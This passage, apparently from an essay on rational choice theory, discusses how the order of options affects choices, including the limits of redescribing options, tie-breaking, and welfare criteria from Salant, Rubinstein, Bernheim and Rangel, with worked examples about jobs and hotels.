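If we can redescribe options however we like, no choices can count as inconsistent. We could treat "the bank job, chosen from the list (bank, hospital)" and "the bank job, chosen from the list (hospital, bank)" as separate options. No option would then appear in more than one choice problem, so every consistency condition would hold trivially. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible rules for choosing from the 64 lists of the accountant's four jobs. Only 24 of these rules fit a strict ranking of the jobs, but all fit some ranking of the redescribed options.

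Redescription therefore needs limits. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, take the moderate view that an apparent inconsistency may show that the model leaves something out, which redefining the options can sometimes add. For example, a modest person who never takes the largest slice of cake is choosing both a slice and what it leaves for others. Unlike labelling each option with the list it appears in, this description explains her choices by something she plausibly cares about.

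Philosophers have tried to turn this idea into general rules. John Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Under this rule, a hotel ranked first on a useful website can be distinguished from the same hotel ranked tenth, because the ranking is evidence of quality. If the chooser knows that the order is random, the two count as the same outcome unless she has some other good reason to care about first place. The rule keeps the theory from being empty, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Sen argued that consistency depends on such outside judgements.

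Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the features of an option from the conditions under which it is chosen by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, he can learn from what she would choose, because the colours stay the same whoever chooses. The order in which she would have looked at the cars is a condition of her choosing, so they would leave it out of the description of the options. They accept that other analysts may make the distinction differently.

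These two tests can give different results. The polite guest has an intelligible reason to prefer accepting a first offer, so Broome's rule lets us count accepting it as part of the outcome. But if her host simply put a biscuit on her plate, she would have no offer to turn down. Bernheim and Rangel's test therefore treats her politeness as part of the act of choosing, so under that test her choices between shortbread and ginger biscuits conflict.

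Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add a list of what a norm forbids. In the apple example, the norm forbids taking an apple when only one is left. The diner must then choose the best permitted option according to a single preference relation, and she does, since she prefers an apple to nothing. But their method allows any list of prohibitions, so an observer who wrote the list after seeing her choices could forbid everything she had not chosen. The method explains her behaviour only if there is separate evidence for the norm, such as what she says or what other diners do.

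Another solution is to allow redescription but restrict the values that people can attach to the new options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours this approach in his response to Baccelli and Mongin. For example, we could assume that being first adds the same positive amount to any option's value. The chooser would then always take either the first option or the best of the rest, and shuffling the rest could change the choice only if some of them tied. This theory can be tested. If it were true of everyone, all the Ontario tasters would have picked the first of five identical samples, but fewer than half did.

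Baccelli and Mongin are more sceptical. They argue that the philosophers' rules do not stop a redescription from making the consistency conditions trivially true. They propose instead to develop each redescription with the tools of decision theory and see what it achieves. Even then, they conclude, redescription saves the conditions from Sen's examples only trivially. In their view, one eventually has to choose between defending the principle and defending the choices that violate it.

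### How much of the effect is tie-breaking?

An order effect counts against the standard theory only if it leads someone to choose an option she likes less than another available one. Someone who likes two wines equally can take whichever comes first without violating the theory, because she never takes a worse wine. For anyone who satisfies partition independence, order can affect only the choice between options she likes equally.

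Even a large order effect may not override any preference between the options. The Ontario tasters' wines were identical, and about 70% of tasters preferred the first of two samples. If a share m of tasters always picked the first and the others split evenly, the first sample's share would be m + (1 − m)/2. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives m = 0.4, so order would have decided the choice for 40% of tasters.

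The effects on Californian ballots are also fairly consistent with voters using order to break ties, since they were smallest in general elections, where many voters prefer a party. But a small average effect does not prove that order rarely overrides preferences, because mistaken votes can cancel out, as most of the votes that partisans cast for the wrong judge did in North Carolina.

An experimenter could find out how common ties are by offering each person the same two options in both orders and then adding a dollar to one of them. Someone with no preference between the original options would take the one with the dollar wherever it appeared, so anyone who still took whichever came first was not simply breaking a tie.

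Someone whose choice depends on the order of the options might be biased towards the first one, but she might also not have made up her mind. Sen observes that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging the options. Someone who cannot decide between a job at a hospital and one at a bank may still be unable to decide if the bank adds a dollar to the salary. If she then chooses by the order of the offers, her preferences are incomplete, but she has not acted against them.

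The argument against rational choice is strongest when the chooser knows the options, can compare them easily, learns nothing from the order and prefers one to the others. The lottery experiment by Besedeš and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions. People seemed to favour lotteries they had already picked, even over some with a better chance of paying off, though picking a lottery earlier did not make it more likely to pay. Repeated misjudgement could explain part of this, but it would not make the lottery they favoured the best choice.

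Evidence like this refutes the claim that people always choose the best option on the menu, but the theory may still be a useful approximation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when departures from the standard theory are small, economists can ignore them and still judge people's welfare almost correctly.

### One pile of letters in two orders

What can choices reveal about someone when order does affect them? Suppose the accountant takes the first job she finds good enough. The hospital job is worth 9 to her, the bank job 6 and the school job 4, and only the hospital and bank jobs are good enough. An observer does not know these values. The letters are in either alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

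| Jobs on offer | Choice in alphabetical order | Choice in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, hospital, school | Bank | Hospital |
| Bank, hospital | Bank | Hospital |
| Bank, school | Bank | Bank |
| Hospital, school | Hospital | Hospital |

Salant and Rubinstein treat the order of the letters as a frame because it doesn't affect which job is best. By contrast, a matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not responding to a frame, because which match is best depends on the woman.

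They ask whether a single preference could produce all the choices seen by an observer who ignores the frame, which here is the order of the options. It could if the chooser's decisions meet two conditions. One is that her choices within each order fit a ranking. In this example they do, because her ranking is bank, hospital, school when the options appear in alphabetical order and hospital, bank, school when they appear in reverse.

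The other condition connects choices made in different orders. Suppose she chooses x from menu A in some order and y from menu B in some order, and y is also in A. Then she must choose x from A and B combined in some order. For example, she chooses the bank from the bank and the hospital, and the hospital from the hospital and the school, so she must choose the bank from all three in some order. She does when the order is alphabetical. All her choices meet this condition, and they fit a preference in which the bank and the hospital tie and the school ranks below them.

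Someone who always takes the job at the top of the pile fails the second condition. When the hospital is paired with either of the other jobs, she takes it in one of the orders, but she never takes it when all three are offered, because it is always in the middle. No single preference can explain this, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. If the observer saw all six orders, each job would sometimes be at the top, and her choices would fit a preference in which all three jobs tie. That preference would describe her behaviour but would not show which job she would like.

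Bernheim and Rangel want to use only a person's choices to judge what is better for her. They count x as better than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the order of the options. If her choices in each order fit a ranking, x must be above y in all the rankings. By this standard, the bank and the hospital are both better for the accountant than the school, but neither is better than the other.

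This criterion cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. She would have to choose something from a menu of all three, but she could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another available option. The criterion also never implies that she should have chosen differently, because she never chooses an option that it ranks below another on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property can rank one option above another only where theirs does too.

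The drawback of this caution is that it may leave few comparisons. It leaves none for the person who always takes the top letter, since she chooses each job over each of the others in at least one order, so any job would count as the best for her. Bernheim and Rangel give a similar example with jam. A shopper picks strawberry over any one other flavour, but buys nothing when she sees thirty. Both strawberry and buying nothing count as best for her on the large menu, because her choices support both.

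They accept that conflicts across all conceivable situations could make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They propose excluding some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the chooser. For the accountant, the hospital is better than the bank if we exclude the alphabetical pile, but the bank is better if we exclude the reverse pile, and we cannot tell from her choices which pile to exclude.

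Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, offer a possible reason to discount some choices. Buyers see a seller's frame only at the point of sale, so its effect on how attractive a product seems is likely to fade. This suggests giving more weight to what people would choose later, when the frame is gone. But waiting does not supply missing information, so if the accountant never opened the hospital's letter, after a month she will still not know its contents.

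Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists cannot avoid referring to mental preferences, the ones in a person's head. They imagine someone who receives two candidates' files in a pile, with A on top of B. He ignores what is in the files and chooses A because he prefers the top of the pile, but an observer might conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate.

The accountant's choices also do not reveal that she prefers the hospital job. When the bank job is in the pile too, she gets the hospital job only if the pile is reversed. Salant and Rubinstein note that a planner who could arrange the options would want the better ones nearer the top. To do this, he would have to know which job she prefers, which he could not learn from her choices in these two orders.

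People can also have preferences about things they never get to choose. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, two players each choose a or b. Both do best if both choose a, second best if both choose b, and worst if they choose differently. Neither player controls the other's choice, so no choice in the game shows that the players prefer both choosing a to both choosing b. But an economist who calls the outcome where both choose b inefficient relies on this preference.

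Bernheim replies that defining welfare as well-being is appealing, but that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious difficulties. He and Rangel use choices themselves as the guide to welfare, not as evidence of something else. The accountant's adviser can therefore use their approach to rule out the school job without any theory of what makes her happy, but not to decide how to arrange the letters. For that, he could ask her what she thinks of each job, or have her read both good letters and compare them, but either way he would have to decide which answers or choices to trust.

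### Three meanings of "rational"

People who call a choice rational may mean that the person's choices are consistent, that she gets what she wants, or that her way of choosing works well in the situations she usually faces. The same behaviour can be rational in one of these senses and not in another.

Suppose a traveller is choosing one of three hotels, which are worth 10, 7 and 4 to her. She doesn't know how good each hotel is until she reads about it, and the effort of reading about each one after the first reduces her gain by 1. She could make a habit of taking the first hotel on the list, or of reading about all three and taking the best. If a website lists the best hotel first, taking the first gives her 10 and reading about all three gives her 8. If the order is random, taking the first gives her 7 on average, and reading about all three still gives her 8.

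| | Take the first | Read about all three |
|---|---|---|
| Same hotel in every order? | No | Yes |
| Average result from random lists | 7 | 8 |
| Average result if nine lists in ten put the best hotel first | 9.7 | 8 |

An experimenter who shuffled the hotels would find that taking the first is inconsistent and leads to worse results. But it is the better of these two habits if the best hotel comes first in more than a third of the lists the traveller usually sees and the other lists are in random order. Conversely, Rubinstein and Salant's man who always does the opposite of what makes him happy is perfectly consistent but completely fails to get what he wants.

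Writers do not always say which meaning of "rational" they intend. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* calls it irrational when a consumer overlooks coffee, her favourite drink, and picks juice over tea. But she chose the better of the two drinks she noticed, so a fixed ranking and limited attention explain her choice.

The argument at the start of this section concerns only consistency. Showing that order makes people fail by their own standards also requires evidence of what they want. For the North Carolina voters, party affiliation provided that evidence. Partisans who voted for the wrong judge failed to get what they wanted. Still, assuming that the parties always appear in the same order could be a useful habit where most ballots keep to one order.

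Judging whether a habit fits its environment also requires knowing what the chooser usually encounters. In Freidin and Kacelnik's experiment, signals that identified the context improved starlings' choices when prey appeared one at a time but worsened them when prey appeared in pairs. An experiment that offered only pairs would have missed the benefit.
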